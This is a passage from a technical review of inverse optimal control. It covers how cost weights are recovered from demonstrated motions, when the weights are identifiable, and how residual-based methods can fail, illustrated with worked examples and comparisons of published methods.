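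They compared this with three methods that solve the forward problem repeatedly. One is the bilevel method of Mombaur and colleagues. The other two, by Abbeel and Ng and by Ratliff and colleagues, are designed to find weights that give the demonstration a lower cost than other trajectories by some margin. The test systems were randomly chosen linear systems with quadratic costs, a unicycle, and an elastic rod held by a robot gripper at each end. For the rod, position along its length replaces time, and the unknown weights are its stiffnesses. Every method received one perfect observation per trial, and the table gives averages over 50 trials.

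| Test | Mombaur and colleagues | Abbeel and Ng | Ratliff and colleagues | Pontryagin residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: computing time | 280 s | 68 s | 117 s | 4 s |
| Linear: error in weights | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Unicycle: computing time | 448 s | 63 s | 280 s | 2 s |
| Unicycle: error in weights | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rod: computing time | 95 s | 9 s | 15 s | 1 s |
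| Rod: error in weights | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The comparison favours the residual method in some respects. It uses exact data, which suit that method best. The methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Ratliff and colleagues are designed to find a cost that produces similar behaviour, not to recover the true weights. Johnson and colleagues also ran the bilevel method with a basic search routine instead of the faster ones that Mombaur and colleagues discuss, so the 280 and 448 seconds may overstate the gap in computation time.

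Johnson and colleagues also tested a true cost with added sine and cosine terms that were missing from the list of features. When these terms were large, all four methods reproduced the motion about equally well. As the terms shrank, the residual method kept improving on the linear system and the unicycle, while the other three levelled off. On the rod, all four levelled off because the forward solver stopped before exactly reaching the observed shape.

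### Weights that change during the motion

Constant weights describe many tasks poorly. For example, when someone picks up a cup on the way to a shelf, the distance to the cup matters only for a moment. A small set of parameters can describe how each weight rises and falls over time. This leaves fewer unknowns than a separate weight for each feature at each time step, which would require 3,000 weights for ten features and 300 steps.

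Englert and colleagues compared three ways to describe how a cost's weight changes over time, using a simulated arm with seven joints. They computed three optimal motions of 50 steps, with a cost that drew the hand to a target only in steps 25 to 30. They then tried to recover this period from the motions. The first version had a separate weight for each step. The second added up 30 narrow bell curves (radial basis functions), spaced evenly over time, and estimated only their heights. The third used a single bell curve and estimated its height, centre and width.

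All three versions found the right period. The two with bell curves also gave the target some weight just outside it, which the researchers consider reasonable because the hand was still near the target then. The researchers preferred the 30 fixed curves, which can form many profiles and, unlike the single curve, keep the problem convex. Since the demonstrations were exact optima, the test shows that, under ideal conditions, the method can find when the cost changes.

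### Recordings that cover only part of a motion

Another way to detect a change in the weights is to estimate them separately from short stretches of the motion. This causes a problem when a stretch ends before the motion is over, because the demonstrator chose the recorded inputs partly for their effect on later states, which the observer never sees.

Suppose the observer records only the moving point's positions 13, 5 and 2. If the observer assumes that the motion ended there, the costates are ν₂ = 4w₂ and ν₁ = 14w₂. The input conditions become −16w₁ + 14w₂ = 0 and −6w₁ + 4w₂ = 0, and no non-zero weights satisfy both. Least squares with weights that sum to one gives (0.46, 0.54) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

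Jin and colleagues solve this by keeping one more costate as an unknown, here ν₃, which stands for the effect on everything after the recording. The conditions are now:

−16w₁ + 14w₂ + ν₃ = 0

−6w₁ + 4w₂ + ν₃ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₁ = w₂, which is correct, and ν₃ = 1 when the weights sum to one. Jin and colleagues call the matrix of coefficients the recovery matrix. It has one column for each weight and each state component, and one row for each input at each recorded step. The weights are determined up to scale if the matrix's rank, the number of independent equations it contains, is one less than the number of columns. In the example, there are three columns, so two independent rows suffice. The number of steps needed is at least the required rank divided by the number of inputs, and it can be far higher if the motion changes little.

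Noise usually makes all the columns independent, so only zero satisfies the equations exactly. Jin and colleagues therefore examine the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the equations restrict the unknowns in different directions. Their algorithm adds time steps until the second-smallest singular value is much larger than the smallest, typically 100 times larger, and then computes the weights by least squares.

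The test used a linear system with two state components, one input and 100 time steps. Methods that treat the recorded stretch as the whole motion needed about 25 steps for a correct estimate when the recording began at step 1, and about 60 when it began at step 3. When it began at step 6 or later, their estimates converged to a negative weight for the feature with the largest true weight, and this error disappeared only when the recording reached the end of the motion. With the additional costate, the estimate was correct after about 20 steps wherever the recording began.

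In a simulated two-joint arm whose motion lasted 2,000 steps, the algorithm needed an average of 65 steps at the lowest noise level and 289 at the highest. The relative error in the weights stayed below 0.2%. At the middle noise level, adding four irrelevant features to the two real ones raised the number of steps needed from 101 to 414, with an error of 0.3%.

Menner and colleagues reach a similar solution through Bellman's principle of optimality. If a whole motion is optimal, every piece of it must be optimal between its own start and end states. They therefore treat each recorded piece as a shortest-path problem with a fixed end point. The multiplier of the end-point constraint is an additional unknown that accounts for the rest of the motion, as the additional costate does for Jin and colleagues. In the example, fixing the end at 2 gives −16w₁ + 10w₂ + ν = 0 and −6w₁ + ν = 0, where ν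 is this multiplier, so again w₁ = w₂.

In their pendulum simulation, about half a second of data was enough to recover the true cost when the end point was fixed. Two methods without the end-point constraint, one based on the KKT conditions and one on maximum likelihood, failed even with 1,000 seconds of data. They still estimated a weight of about 1 for the product of angle and angular velocity, although its true weight was zero. Because the method can use any piece of a recording, the observer can also choose the part where the motion is most plausibly optimal. In their study of human arm movements, Menner and colleagues left out the final part, where people made small corrections.

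Neither approach can recover the weight of a feature that acts only after the recording stops. For example, if the cost includes the distance to a target at the final step and the recording ends earlier, this feature has no gradient in the recorded steps, and the additional unknown includes its influence on them.

### Unknown dynamics

All these calculations use the derivatives of f, so the observer has to know how the system responds to its inputs. Two recent methods remove this requirement for linear systems with quadratic costs and no time limit. For such systems, the best input is a fixed linear function of the state, u = −Kx, and regressing the recorded inputs on the recorded states gives the gain matrix K.

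In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) estimate the dynamics and the cost together from one recorded trajectory. The optimality conditions multiply the unknown dynamics by other unknown matrices, which makes the problem non-convex. They replace one of these products with a new unknown, which makes the conditions linear. They also prove that the gap between their algorithm's objective and its optimum is at most a constant divided by the number of iterations.

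In an example with three state components and two inputs, their algorithm took 0.3 seconds and recovered the gain with an error of about 10⁻⁴. Pontryagin differentiable programming, a general-purpose method that also works for nonlinear systems, took 98.4 seconds and had an error of 0.07. Their algorithm reproduced the trajectory more accurately in 72 of 100 random systems.

The method needs an optimal trajectory that varies enough to reveal the gain, and Yu and colleagues leave noisy or suboptimal demonstrations to future work. The method also finds only one of many models that explain the data. Suppose we record a machine whose state decays as ẋ = −x while its input always equals −x. The dynamics ẋ = u with the cost x² + u² explain this behaviour perfectly, but so do the dynamics ẋ = −x/2 + u/2 with the cost 3x² + u². Any positive weights on x² and u² can explain it if we choose the dynamics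 to match. The result can therefore reproduce the demonstration, but it doesn't reveal how the demonstrator weighed error against effort.

Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, reduce this ambiguity by also collecting data from the machine that will imitate the expert. They drive it with varied inputs to learn how it responds, and they choose the input cost themselves. A single convex program then finds a matching state cost, although in general many state costs fit if there are fewer inputs than state components.

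In a simulated power system, the method recovered the expert's gain to within 10⁻⁶ when the data were noise-free and the estimate of that gain was exact. When the estimate was off by 2.5, the versions that required an exact match had no solution. The version that only minimises the mismatch returned a gain that was off by 1.57, which is a large error given that the true gain vector has a length of about 1.8.

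If the imitating machine differs from the expert's, it needs a different gain to move in the same way. Nguyen and Dao show that this gain may not be optimal for any cost that only adds a term for the states to a term for the inputs, so they include a cross term that multiplies states by inputs. In a simulation with altered dynamics, this reduced the error in the gain to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 10.8 for an earlier method without the cross term. But they also prove that, with a cross term, every stabilising gain is optimal for some cost. Obermayer and Muckler warned long ago that finding a cost that fits is no evidence that the expert was minimising it, and their warning therefore applies to any stable machine.

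## When does a demonstration determine the weights?

In the shelf example, the hand's stopping point (1, 1) fixed the ratio of two weights at three to one. Suppose the observer adds a third cost feature, x₂², because the person may also want to keep the hand near height zero. Its gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 2), so the stationarity residual becomes:

r = (2w₁ − 6w₂, 2w₁ + 6w₂ + 2w₃ − λ).

The first component still requires w₁ = 3w₂. But w₃ appears only in the second component, where λ can cancel any value of it because the new gradient is parallel to the constraint gradient. The weights (0.75, 0.25, 0) with λ = 3 and (0.375, 0.125, 0.5) with λ = 2.5 both explain the demonstration exactly. A solver returns only one such answer, and a zero residual does not show whether others exist.

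If we remove the shelf, the first set of weights predicts that the hand stops at (1, −0.5), while the second predicts (1, −0.25). Weights that fit a demonstration perfectly therefore may not generalise. For a shelf at any height above −0.25, both sets predict that the hand rests on the shelf at x₁ = 1. For a lower shelf, their predictions differ because the second set predicts that the hand stops above the shelf.

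### Costs that explain the same motion

Other ambiguities come from the features. If the feature list contains the squared torque twice, and the second copy is four times as large because it uses a different unit, only the sum w₁ + 4w₂ affects the cost. A constant feature, such as the duration of a motion that always takes two seconds, can have any weight. These ambiguities don't affect prediction, and neither does the common scale that normalisation removes, because all the costs that fit predict the same motion in new situations.

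Features can also coincide in the demonstrations but differ elsewhere. When a one-joint arm swings horizontally without friction, its torque equals its inertia times its acceleration, so squared torque is a constant multiple of squared acceleration. If the arm picks up a load, its inertia rises, which changes the movement of someone who trades off torque against distance to a target but not of someone who trades off acceleration against distance.

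If the cost could be any function, no amount of data would determine it. Keshavarz and colleagues point out that if a cost explains all the observed decisions, so does any increasing convex function of it, such as its exponential. *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (2017) gives an example from the control of vehicles and similar systems, in which minimising path length, the integral of squared speed, or travel time at unit speed are equivalent problems. If the list of features is fixed, the only ambiguity left is among costs that can be formed from those features.

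### The rank condition

Eliminating the multipliers turned the stationarity condition into PGw = 0, where the columns of G are the feature gradients and P projects out the span of the active constraints' gradients. The solutions form the null space of PG, which contains the true weights if the demonstration is exactly optimal. With n features, if PG has rank n − 1, the null space is a line through the origin and normalisation selects one point on it, so the weights are identifiable.

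With two features, the rows of PG in the shelf example are (2, −6) and (0, 0), so the rank is one, as required. The third feature adds a column of zeros. The required rank rises to two, but the actual rank stays at one, so the null space becomes a plane. Dahmani and colleagues use an equivalent condition for the larger matrix that also contains the constraint gradients. The rank of that matrix must be at least one less than its number of columns. If the rank equals the number of columns, no weights explain the motion exactly.

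The rank cannot exceed the number of independent directions in which the demonstrator could have moved. In two dimensions, a hand resting on a shelf has only one such direction, along the shelf, so its position can fix only one ratio of weights. A long trajectory has hundreds of such directions, but many of them may yield the same equation.

The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the sign conditions can make the weights unique even when the rank is too low. For example, if there are three features and PGw = 0 reduces to w₁ + w₂ = 0, the null space is a plane, but the only non-negative weights in it that sum to one are (0, 0, 1).

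We can also test uniqueness through the forward problem, by checking how the predicted motion changes with the weights. *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026) proves that if every small change in the normalised weights alters the predicted motion to first order, the weights are locally identifiable, meaning that no other nearby weights give the same motion, although distant ones might. The shelf example fails this test too, because starting from (0.375, 0.125, 0.5), we can shift weight to the third feature while keeping the first two in a three-to-one ratio, and the predicted hand position stays at (1, 1). Dahmani and colleagues suggest using this kind of sensitivity to find redundant features automatically, but leave that to future work.

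### When more demonstrations help

The same weights w must satisfy PGw = 0 for every demonstration, so one can stack the demonstrations' PG matrices vertically. The null space of the stack contains only the weights that explain every demonstration. Another exact demonstration can therefore shrink this null space or leave it unchanged.

In the shelf example, moving the target sideways doesn't help. With the target at (8, −2), the hand stops at (2, 1), and the horizontal condition is 4w₁ − 12w₂ = 0, which is the old equation doubled. A hundred such demonstrations would leave w₃ as uncertain as one does. Lowering the shelf to −1 does help. If the true weights are (0.375, 0.125, 0.5), the hand now stops at (1, −0.25) without touching the shelf, and the conditions are:

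2w₁ − 6w₂ = 0

−0.5w₁ + 3.5w₂ − 0.5w₃ = 0

Together they give the correct ratio, w₁ : w₂ : w₃ = 3 : 1 : 4. For the swinging arm, the useful variation would be a load in the hand.

New starting points are useful if they make the demonstrator move in ways that earlier motions did not reveal. If the moving point from the previous section starts at 0, it stays there, all the gradients are zero and any weights fit. Jin and colleagues give such motions at equilibrium as an example of data that satisfy the optimality equations but are uninformative. If the point starts at 13, it moves through 5, 2 and 1, which determines the weights. Starting at 26 then adds no information, because the point moves through 10, 4 and 2, which only doubles every equation.

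The same holds for any linear system with a quadratic cost and no active inequality constraints. If two trajectories satisfy the conditions for some weights, so does every linear combination of them. Once the starting points form a basis of the state space, meaning that every other starting point is a linear combination of them, further starting points therefore add no information. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs via Mean Field* (2026) uses such a basis for large populations in which each member responds to the average of the others, and proves that the observations then determine the optimal control. Several costs can still be consistent with that control, and the method selects one by minimising a strictly convex function.

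*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) describes a case in which varying the starting point cannot provide enough information to determine the cost. An observer sees only the first action of each plan and knows the quadratic terms of the cost, but not the linear terms, which shift the preferred states and inputs. Each first action is a known matrix times the state, plus an offset that is the same for all states. With four state components and two inputs, the offset gives two equations for the six unknowns in the linear terms, and observing more states adds no new equations.

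Extending a recording has similar limits. Jin and colleagues prove that another time step never lowers the rank of their recovery matrix, provided the dynamics at that step are invertible. But if two different combinations of features make the whole trajectory optimal, no part of the recording can give the matrix the required rank, however long it is. A short list of features may omit something the demonstrator cared about, so that no weights fit, but a long list makes it more likely that some features can replace others.

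### Theorems for linear and control-affine systems

Much of the theory concerns linear systems with quadratic costs, where the unknowns are usually whole matrices instead of a few weights. This can make the cost more ambiguous. Researchers call the inverse problem injective if only one cost, up to scale, fits the optimal trajectories. For linear-quadratic problems with a fixed duration, Jean and Maslovskaya (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control*, defined a canonical class of costs in which either only one cost fits or the fitting costs have a special structure that helps to reconstruct them.

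Jean and Maslovskaya then studied control-affine systems, whose dynamics are linear in the inputs but not necessarily in the state. Robot arms driven by joint torques are an example. *Injectivity of the inverse optimal control problem for control-affine systems* (2019) gives a general approach to uniqueness for quadratic costs and characterises the non-unique cases for a special subclass of these systems.

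*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) proves that one kind of non-uniqueness arises whenever a linear system has fewer independent inputs than state components. For example, a cart has two state components, position p and velocity v, but only one input, its acceleration. The rate of change of p² is 2pv, so integrating 2pv over the motion gives the final value of p² minus its initial value. The driver cannot change the initial value, so a penalty on the final p² has the same effect as a running penalty on 2pv. No demonstration from any starting point can distinguish the two penalties, although the first looks like a preference for finishing near zero and the second like a preference against moving away from it.

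Many earlier results assume that the weights on the inputs are known. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering them uniquely when the feedback matrix, which turns states into inputs, is known for the full duration of the motion. It also gives a less demanding method that uses this matrix at only a few moments, with conditions that guarantee uniqueness but may be stricter than necessary.

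If the dynamics are also unknown, *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* requires the feedback gain to change over time in order to identify them in systems with one input. The gain is constant in problems without a time limit, which is consistent with the ambiguity in Yu and colleagues' method. When the gain varies only slightly, the 2026 paper recommends using the part of the motion where it varies most, or combining motions with different durations or different penalties on the final state.

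### Judging the rank from singular values

A singular value of zero corresponds to a direction in the null space. With noisy data, one has to judge the rank from the singular values, as Jin and colleagues do to decide when a recording is long enough.

With three features and the hand on the shelf, the singular values of PG are 6.3, 0 and 0, so two directions are free. With the lowered shelf, they are 7.2, 0.7 and 0, so only one direction is free, and the two smallest values are clearly separated. If the second-smallest value is also close to zero, very different weights fit almost equally well. This can happen even when the weights are provably unique. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) derives a rank condition for local uniqueness and notes that this condition does not imply robust recovery.

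Colombel, Daney and Charpillet (2022), in *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control*, use the gap to decide whether to accept an answer. They put the gradients of all features and constraints into one matrix, sort its singular values and find the largest drop, measured as a ratio between neighbours. If the drop comes just before the smallest value, they accept a one-dimensional null space and read the weights from it. If it comes earlier, more than one direction may be free. If it lies among the largest values, they treat the matrix as having full rank and return no weights. They also check beforehand whether the feature gradients are linearly independent. Unlike the quadratic program of Englert and colleagues, their calculation allows negative weights, and they reject any answer that contains them.

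Colombel's doctoral thesis, *Analyse du mouvement humain pour l'assistance à la personne* (2022), describes the experiment in detail. A simulated two-joint arm moved between the same two postures in ten ways, each optimal for different weights on torque, jerk, acceleration and power at the two joints. The researchers then altered the list of features, estimated the weights and computed a new motion from them. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the estimated weights have the correct ratios. All numbers are averages over the ten motions.

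| Features in the list | Dimension of null space found | Similarity to true weights | Error of new motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct ones | 1.1 | 1.00 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Six irrelevant ones added | 1.1 | 1.00 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A copy of one feature added | 1.8 | 0.15 | 140 |
| One needed feature missing | 0.1 | 0.78 | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

With the correct list of features, the test found a one-dimensional null space for nine of the ten motions. It found two dimensions for the tenth, which was a false alarm because the estimated weights were right. When a needed feature was missing, the test correctly found no null space in nine of ten cases. Researchers following the test would therefore have discarded most of the weights in the last row.

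The copied feature did more damage than a duplicate should, probably because the calculation allows negative weights. If one feature is four times another, weights of 4 on the smaller and −1 on the larger give a cost of zero for every motion, so this useless combination lies in the null space. Requiring non-negative weights would exclude it. The separate check of the feature gradients detected the copy in all ten cases, and removing it gave the correct weights.

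Colombel recommends including as many features as possible while watching for such copies. The second row of the table supports this for exact data. For noisy data, however, Jin and colleagues found that the observer needs a longer recording with more features.

Colombel and colleagues also added noise at eight levels. In one version, they added noise of the same variance to the angles, velocities and accelerations. For each of the ten motions, the new motion became useless above some noise level, and the test always found full rank above that level. For three motions, the test already found full rank at lower noise, where the error of the new motion was still at most 0.1, so the test was too cautious there. In the more realistic version, they added noise only to the angles and computed the velocities and accelerations from these noisy angles by differentiation, which amplifies errors. Even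 the most robust motions became useless at a variance of about 10⁻⁵.

The gap is therefore more useful for detecting a bad answer than for confirming a good one. It also depends on the units of the features, because rescaling one column changes the singular values. A clear gap supports a unique answer only for the assumed features and constraints, and noise can still bias that answer.

### True weights or the right behaviour?

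How unique the recovered cost must be depends on its purpose. Any cost that produces the same control law is enough to predict what a demonstrator will do under the same dynamics and constraints. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) applies this idea to linear systems, estimating the feedback gain without requiring the true cost matrix. When the cost is not identifiable, one can at best recover a matrix that yields the correct gain.

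*Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) leaves identifiability to future research but still argues for estimating a cost rather than copying the control law, because a copied law is fragile in states that the demonstrations did not cover. Small errors or a new environment can carry a robot into such states. A law derived from a cost is more robust there because it uses the structure of the cost. The shelf example limits this advantage, since two costs that fit the demonstrations equally well can differ where the robot needs guidance.

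A robot that has to act under new constraints needs only a cost that produces the right motion under those constraints, not the full set of true weights. To test whether the recovered cost is good enough, one can choose several very different weight vectors from the null space and solve the forward problem with each. If the planned motions agree, the remaining ambiguity in the weights doesn't matter for that task. If they disagree, the new situation is a good choice for the next demonstration.

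Researchers who want to know whether people care more about effort or smoothness need the true weights, at least up to scale. For them, an ambiguity like the one between the two descriptions of the cart driver is a problem even if it never affects a prediction. A close reconstruction of the motion also doesn't guarantee accurate weights. In one of Colombel's noisy simulations, the error of the reconstructed motion was only 0.07, but the similarity between the recovered and true weights was down to 0.78.

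## What does the assumption of exact local optimality demand, and what does it leave out?

Inverse KKT requires only that a demonstration be locally optimal. A skilled driver who takes every bend perfectly but follows the worse of two roads meets this requirement. Levine and Koltun (2012) use this example in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* to explain why people may find locally optimal demonstrations easier to give than globally optimal ones.

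Suppose the driver's cost is a weighted sum of minutes (w₁) and kilometres (w₂). One road takes 40 minutes and is 50 kilometres long, the other takes 50 minutes and is 35 kilometres long, and the driver chooses the second. An observer who assumes global optimality concludes that 50w₁ + 35w₂ ≤ 40w₁ + 50w₂, so w₁ is at most 0.6 if the weights sum to one. But if the driver takes this road out of habit and w₁ is really 0.8, the observer has ruled out the true value. Inverse KKT uses only how the driver takes the bends on the chosen road and ignores the choice between roads.

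This caution wastes information when the demonstrator did choose the best road, because the inequality would then be true and narrow down the weights. Levine and Koltun acknowledge the same disadvantage in their method. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* proves a related result about obstacles. Globally optimal demonstrations can reveal any forbidden position that locally optimal ones can, if the observer can also check which lower-cost trajectories the demonstrator passed up.

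### What has to be exact

The observer must know the demonstrator's features, constraints and dynamics, and the demonstration must be exactly stationary. A missing feature or constraint often leaves a large residual, which serves as a warning, but an error in the dynamics may leave no residual.

Take the moving point that went through the positions 13, 5, 2 and 1, with equal weights on squared inputs and squared positions. Suppose the observer records only the positions and wrongly believes that one unit of input moves the point by 0.8 instead of 1. The inputs then appear to be −10, −3.75 and −1.25, and the input conditions become:

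−20w₁ + 12.8w₂ = 0

−7.5w₁ + 4.8w₂ = 0

−2.5w₁ + 1.6w₂ = 0

All three hold exactly when w₁ = 0.64w₂. The observer therefore finds the weights (0.39, 0.61) instead of (0.5, 0.5), with a residual of zero. A similar problem arises if the demonstrator, rather than the observer, is mistaken. Someone who lifts an empty cup expecting it to be full makes a movement planned for a full cup, so the observer needs to use the mass that the person expected.

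The functions also have to be smooth. Rickenbach and colleagues assume that the features, constraints and dynamics have continuous second derivatives. A feature that equals one inside a forbidden zone and zero outside is flat on both sides of the boundary, so a demonstration that stays outside provides no information about the feature's weight.

Exactness matters for the constraints as well. Rickenbach and colleagues point out that a point recorded with Gaussian noise has zero probability of lying exactly on a constraint. Enforcing complementary slackness strictly then removes every inequality constraint from the estimate, as it removed the shelf when the observer recorded the hand slightly above it. Researchers who study human motion mostly avoid this problem by leaving out inequality constraints. Bečanović and colleagues justify this by noting that people rarely reach their limits in normal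 movement.

### Maxima and saddle points

Even if all these assumptions hold except that the demonstrator was minimising the assumed cost, the residual can be zero. Consider an arm of length 1 with a single joint at the origin, so the hand can reach only the points on a circle. This gives the equality constraint h(x) = ‖x‖² − 1 = 0. The cost features are the squared distances from the hand to two targets, a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 2). Suppose the hand stops at (−0.71, −0.71), so that the arm points directly away from the midpoint between the targets. Stationarity requires:

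2w₁(x̂ − a) + 2w₂(x̂ − b) + 2νx̂ = 0.

The two coordinates of x̂ are equal, so subtracting one component of this equation from the other gives w₁ = w₂. With weights of one half each and ν = −2.41, the residual is zero. But the cost at x̂ is 7.83, the highest on the circle. The lowest cost, 2.17, is on the opposite side, so a robot that minimises the learned cost would move its hand there instead of to x̂.

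Stationarity still holds if all weights and multipliers change sign, so the residual cannot distinguish someone who minimises a cost from someone who maximises it. Only the sign conditions separate the two. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* gives an example in which the observer tries to infer an obstacle from two paths around it. With 20 unknown cost weights, all positive, the inference succeeded. With just two unknown weights, which could also be negative, it failed completely, because the paths were also consistent with someone who wanted to travel as far as possible through empty space.

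In the arm example, however, the weights are positive and both features are convex. Every KKT point of a convex problem is a global minimum, so a KKT point can be a maximum here only because the constraint is curved.

With more than one free direction, a stationary point can also be a saddle, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. An example is the great-circle path between two cities that goes the long way round the globe. Adding a small wiggle makes the path longer, but sliding its middle sideways makes it shorter. The gradient of the path length is zero, although the traveller has not minimised the length.

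Second derivatives can exclude these cases. Without constraints, as Diehl and Gros, in *Constrained Nonlinear Optimization*, state, a point with zero gradient is a strict local minimum if the cost curves upwards in every direction and a strict local maximum if it curves downwards in every direction. With constraints, one has to use the curvature of the Lagrangian:

H = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇²cᵢ(x̂) + Σⱼ λⱼ ∇²gⱼ(x̂) + Σₖ νₖ ∇²hₖ(x̂).

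The matrix H is the Hessian of the Lagrangian, which contains its second derivatives with respect to the trajectory. *SPPID* (2026) states the second-order sufficient condition. A KKT point is a strict local minimum if dᵀHd > 0 for every non-zero direction d that meets three requirements:

- d is perpendicular to the gradients of all equality constraints.
- d is perpendicular to the gradients of all active inequality constraints with a positive multiplier.
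- d does not lead out of the permitted region, to first order, at active inequality constraints whose multiplier is zero.

For the arm, the only such direction is along the circle. The features and the constraint all have second derivatives of 2 in every direction, so the curvature is 2 + 2ν. With ν = −2.41 this is −2.83, which confirms that the point is a maximum. The curvature of the cost alone is +2, because it does not include the bend of the circle.

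Given a suitable constraint qualification, local minima satisfy a slightly weaker condition. *On a conjecture in second-order optimality conditions* (2017) describes this condition, which requires that, for some choice of multipliers, dᵀHd is at least zero for every direction d perpendicular to the gradients of the active constraints. One could add this requirement to inverse KKT without losing convexity, because H is linear in w, λ and ν once the demonstration is fixed. But the result would no longer be a quadratic program. The solver would have to ensure that H has no negative eigenvalues when restricted to those directions, and H has 1,400 rows for seven joints recorded at 200 instants.

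Englert and colleagues mention requiring a positive-definite Hessian at the demonstrations as a possible way to exclude the zero solution, but they instead constrain the weights to sum to one. This takes less computation but does not exclude maxima or saddle points. A safeguard that takes less computation than the Hessian constraint is to compute the Hessian once, after finding the weights, and check its curvature. Another is to start a planner from a slightly perturbed version of the demonstration and see whether it stays close to the original.

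### Why a small residual can hide a large error

The residual is a slope, and a point's distance from the optimum also depends on the curvature. Researchers still usually take a small residual as a sign of nearly optimal behaviour, as Keshavarz and colleagues do when they define approximate optimality.

Let x* be a local minimum and x̂ the demonstration, with no active constraints. The gradient is zero at x* and grows in proportion to the distance from it, so near the minimum:

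r ≈ H(x̂ − x*), and hence x̂ − x* ≈ H⁻¹r.

The excess cost is the difference between the cost of the demonstration and that of the minimum. Near x*, this is ½(x̂ − x*)ᵀH(x̂ − x*), and inserting the displacement gives:

excess cost ≈ ½ rᵀH⁻¹r.

Where constraints are active, the same formulas apply to the directions they leave free.

The cost f = ½(100x² + 0.01y²) is lowest at the origin. The points (0.01, 0) and (0, 1) both have an excess cost of 0.005, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), so the first point's residual is 100 times as long and its squared residual is 10,000 times as large. The point (0, 100) has a residual as long as that of (0.01, 0), but its excess cost is 50. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) illustrates such costs with an ellipse of points with equal cost, which is narrow where the curvature is large. Here the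 ellipse for a cost of 0.005 extends only 0.01 from the origin along the x-axis but 1 along the y-axis.

The cost of a robot trajectory usually rises steeply in some directions and slowly in others. If the cost is the sum of squared accelerations, it rises steeply for a tremor that alternates from one time step to the next and slowly for a gradual sway. Away from the ends of the motion, such a tremor has about 16 million times the excess cost of an equally large sway with a period of 200 steps, and about 270 trillion times the squared residual. Minimising the squared residual therefore gives far too much influence to small, rapid deviations and almost none to slow ones.

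This can change which weights the method selects. Suppose a hand moving on a line stops at 1. One feature, 50(x − 0.99)², pulls it strongly towards 0.99, and another, 0.005(x + 9)², pulls it weakly towards −9. Their slopes at 1 are 1 and 0.1, so the residual is w₁ + 0.1w₂. With non-negative weights that sum to one, the residual is smallest at w = (0, 1), but solving the forward problem with these weights puts the hand at −9. Putting all the weight on the first feature predicts 0.99, close to the observed 1, but gives a residual ten times as large.

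Bounding the excess cost requires a lower limit on the curvature. If the curvature is at least m > 0 in every direction everywhere, the excess cost is at most ‖r‖²/(2m). In the ellipse example, m is 0.01, so a residual of 1 allows an excess cost of up to 50, which occurs at the point (0, 100). Non-convex problems have no such m, so *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* describes the relation between KKT violation and excess cost as generally unknown.

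### Levine and Koltun's likelihood

Using the excess cost in place of the squared residual corrects for curvature, but it doesn't yet give a usable method. Both quantities fall to zero when all weights do. Levine and Koltun solve this with a probabilistic model of the demonstrator, the maximum entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. It assumes that people choose better trajectories exponentially more often. They express this in terms of rewards, which are negative costs. For a cost f, the probability density of the demonstration is:

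p(x̂) = exp(−f(x̂)) / ∫ exp(−f(x)) dx.

A trajectory that costs one unit more is therefore less likely by a factor of about 2.7. The integral runs over all trajectories that the demonstrator could have chosen, which makes it impractical to compute for a robot with many joints. Levine and Koltun approximate it by replacing f with a quadratic function around the demonstration:

f(x̂ + d) ≈ f(x̂) + rᵀd + ½dᵀHd.

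The integral then has a closed form, (2π)^(n/2) (det H)^(−1/2) exp(−f(x̂) + ½rᵀH⁻¹r), where n is the number of free variables. Dividing by it cancels f(x̂), and taking the logarithm leaves:

log p(x̂) ≈ −½ rᵀH⁻¹r + ½ log det H − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term is minus the excess cost. The second is large when few trajectories near the demonstration are almost as good as the best one, because the volume of the region within a given excess cost is proportional to 1/√(det H). If every trajectory had zero cost, the first term would reach its maximum of zero, but the second would fall to minus infinity.

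For the hand that stopped at 1, with non-negative weights, this likelihood is highest at w = (100, 0), which selects the first feature and predicts 0.99. The weights need no normalisation, and changing a feature's units only rescales its weight. The overall size of the weights now also indicates how careful the demonstrator was, with larger weights meaning more care. At the best scale, the excess cost of a single demonstration is n/2, where n is the number of free variables.

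The log-determinant also excludes maxima. It tends to minus infinity as the curvature in any direction falls to zero, so it acts as a barrier that keeps the weights where the demonstration is a local minimum. For the arm that points away from both targets, the method would need negative weights, which correctly describe someone avoiding the targets.

Starting weights inside this barrier are hard to find, so Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that has no slope at the demonstrations but curves upwards equally in all directions. They double its weight until H is positive definite for every demonstration, then gradually reduce it to zero during the optimisation.

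Their method treats the inputs, such as joint torques, as the free variables, and the dynamics determine the states. This removes the costates from the problem. The time needed to solve for H⁻¹r grows with the cube of the number of inputs, but if the curvature of the dynamics is ignored, it grows only linearly with the length of the motion. In their tests, this shortcut gave results similar to the full calculation's.

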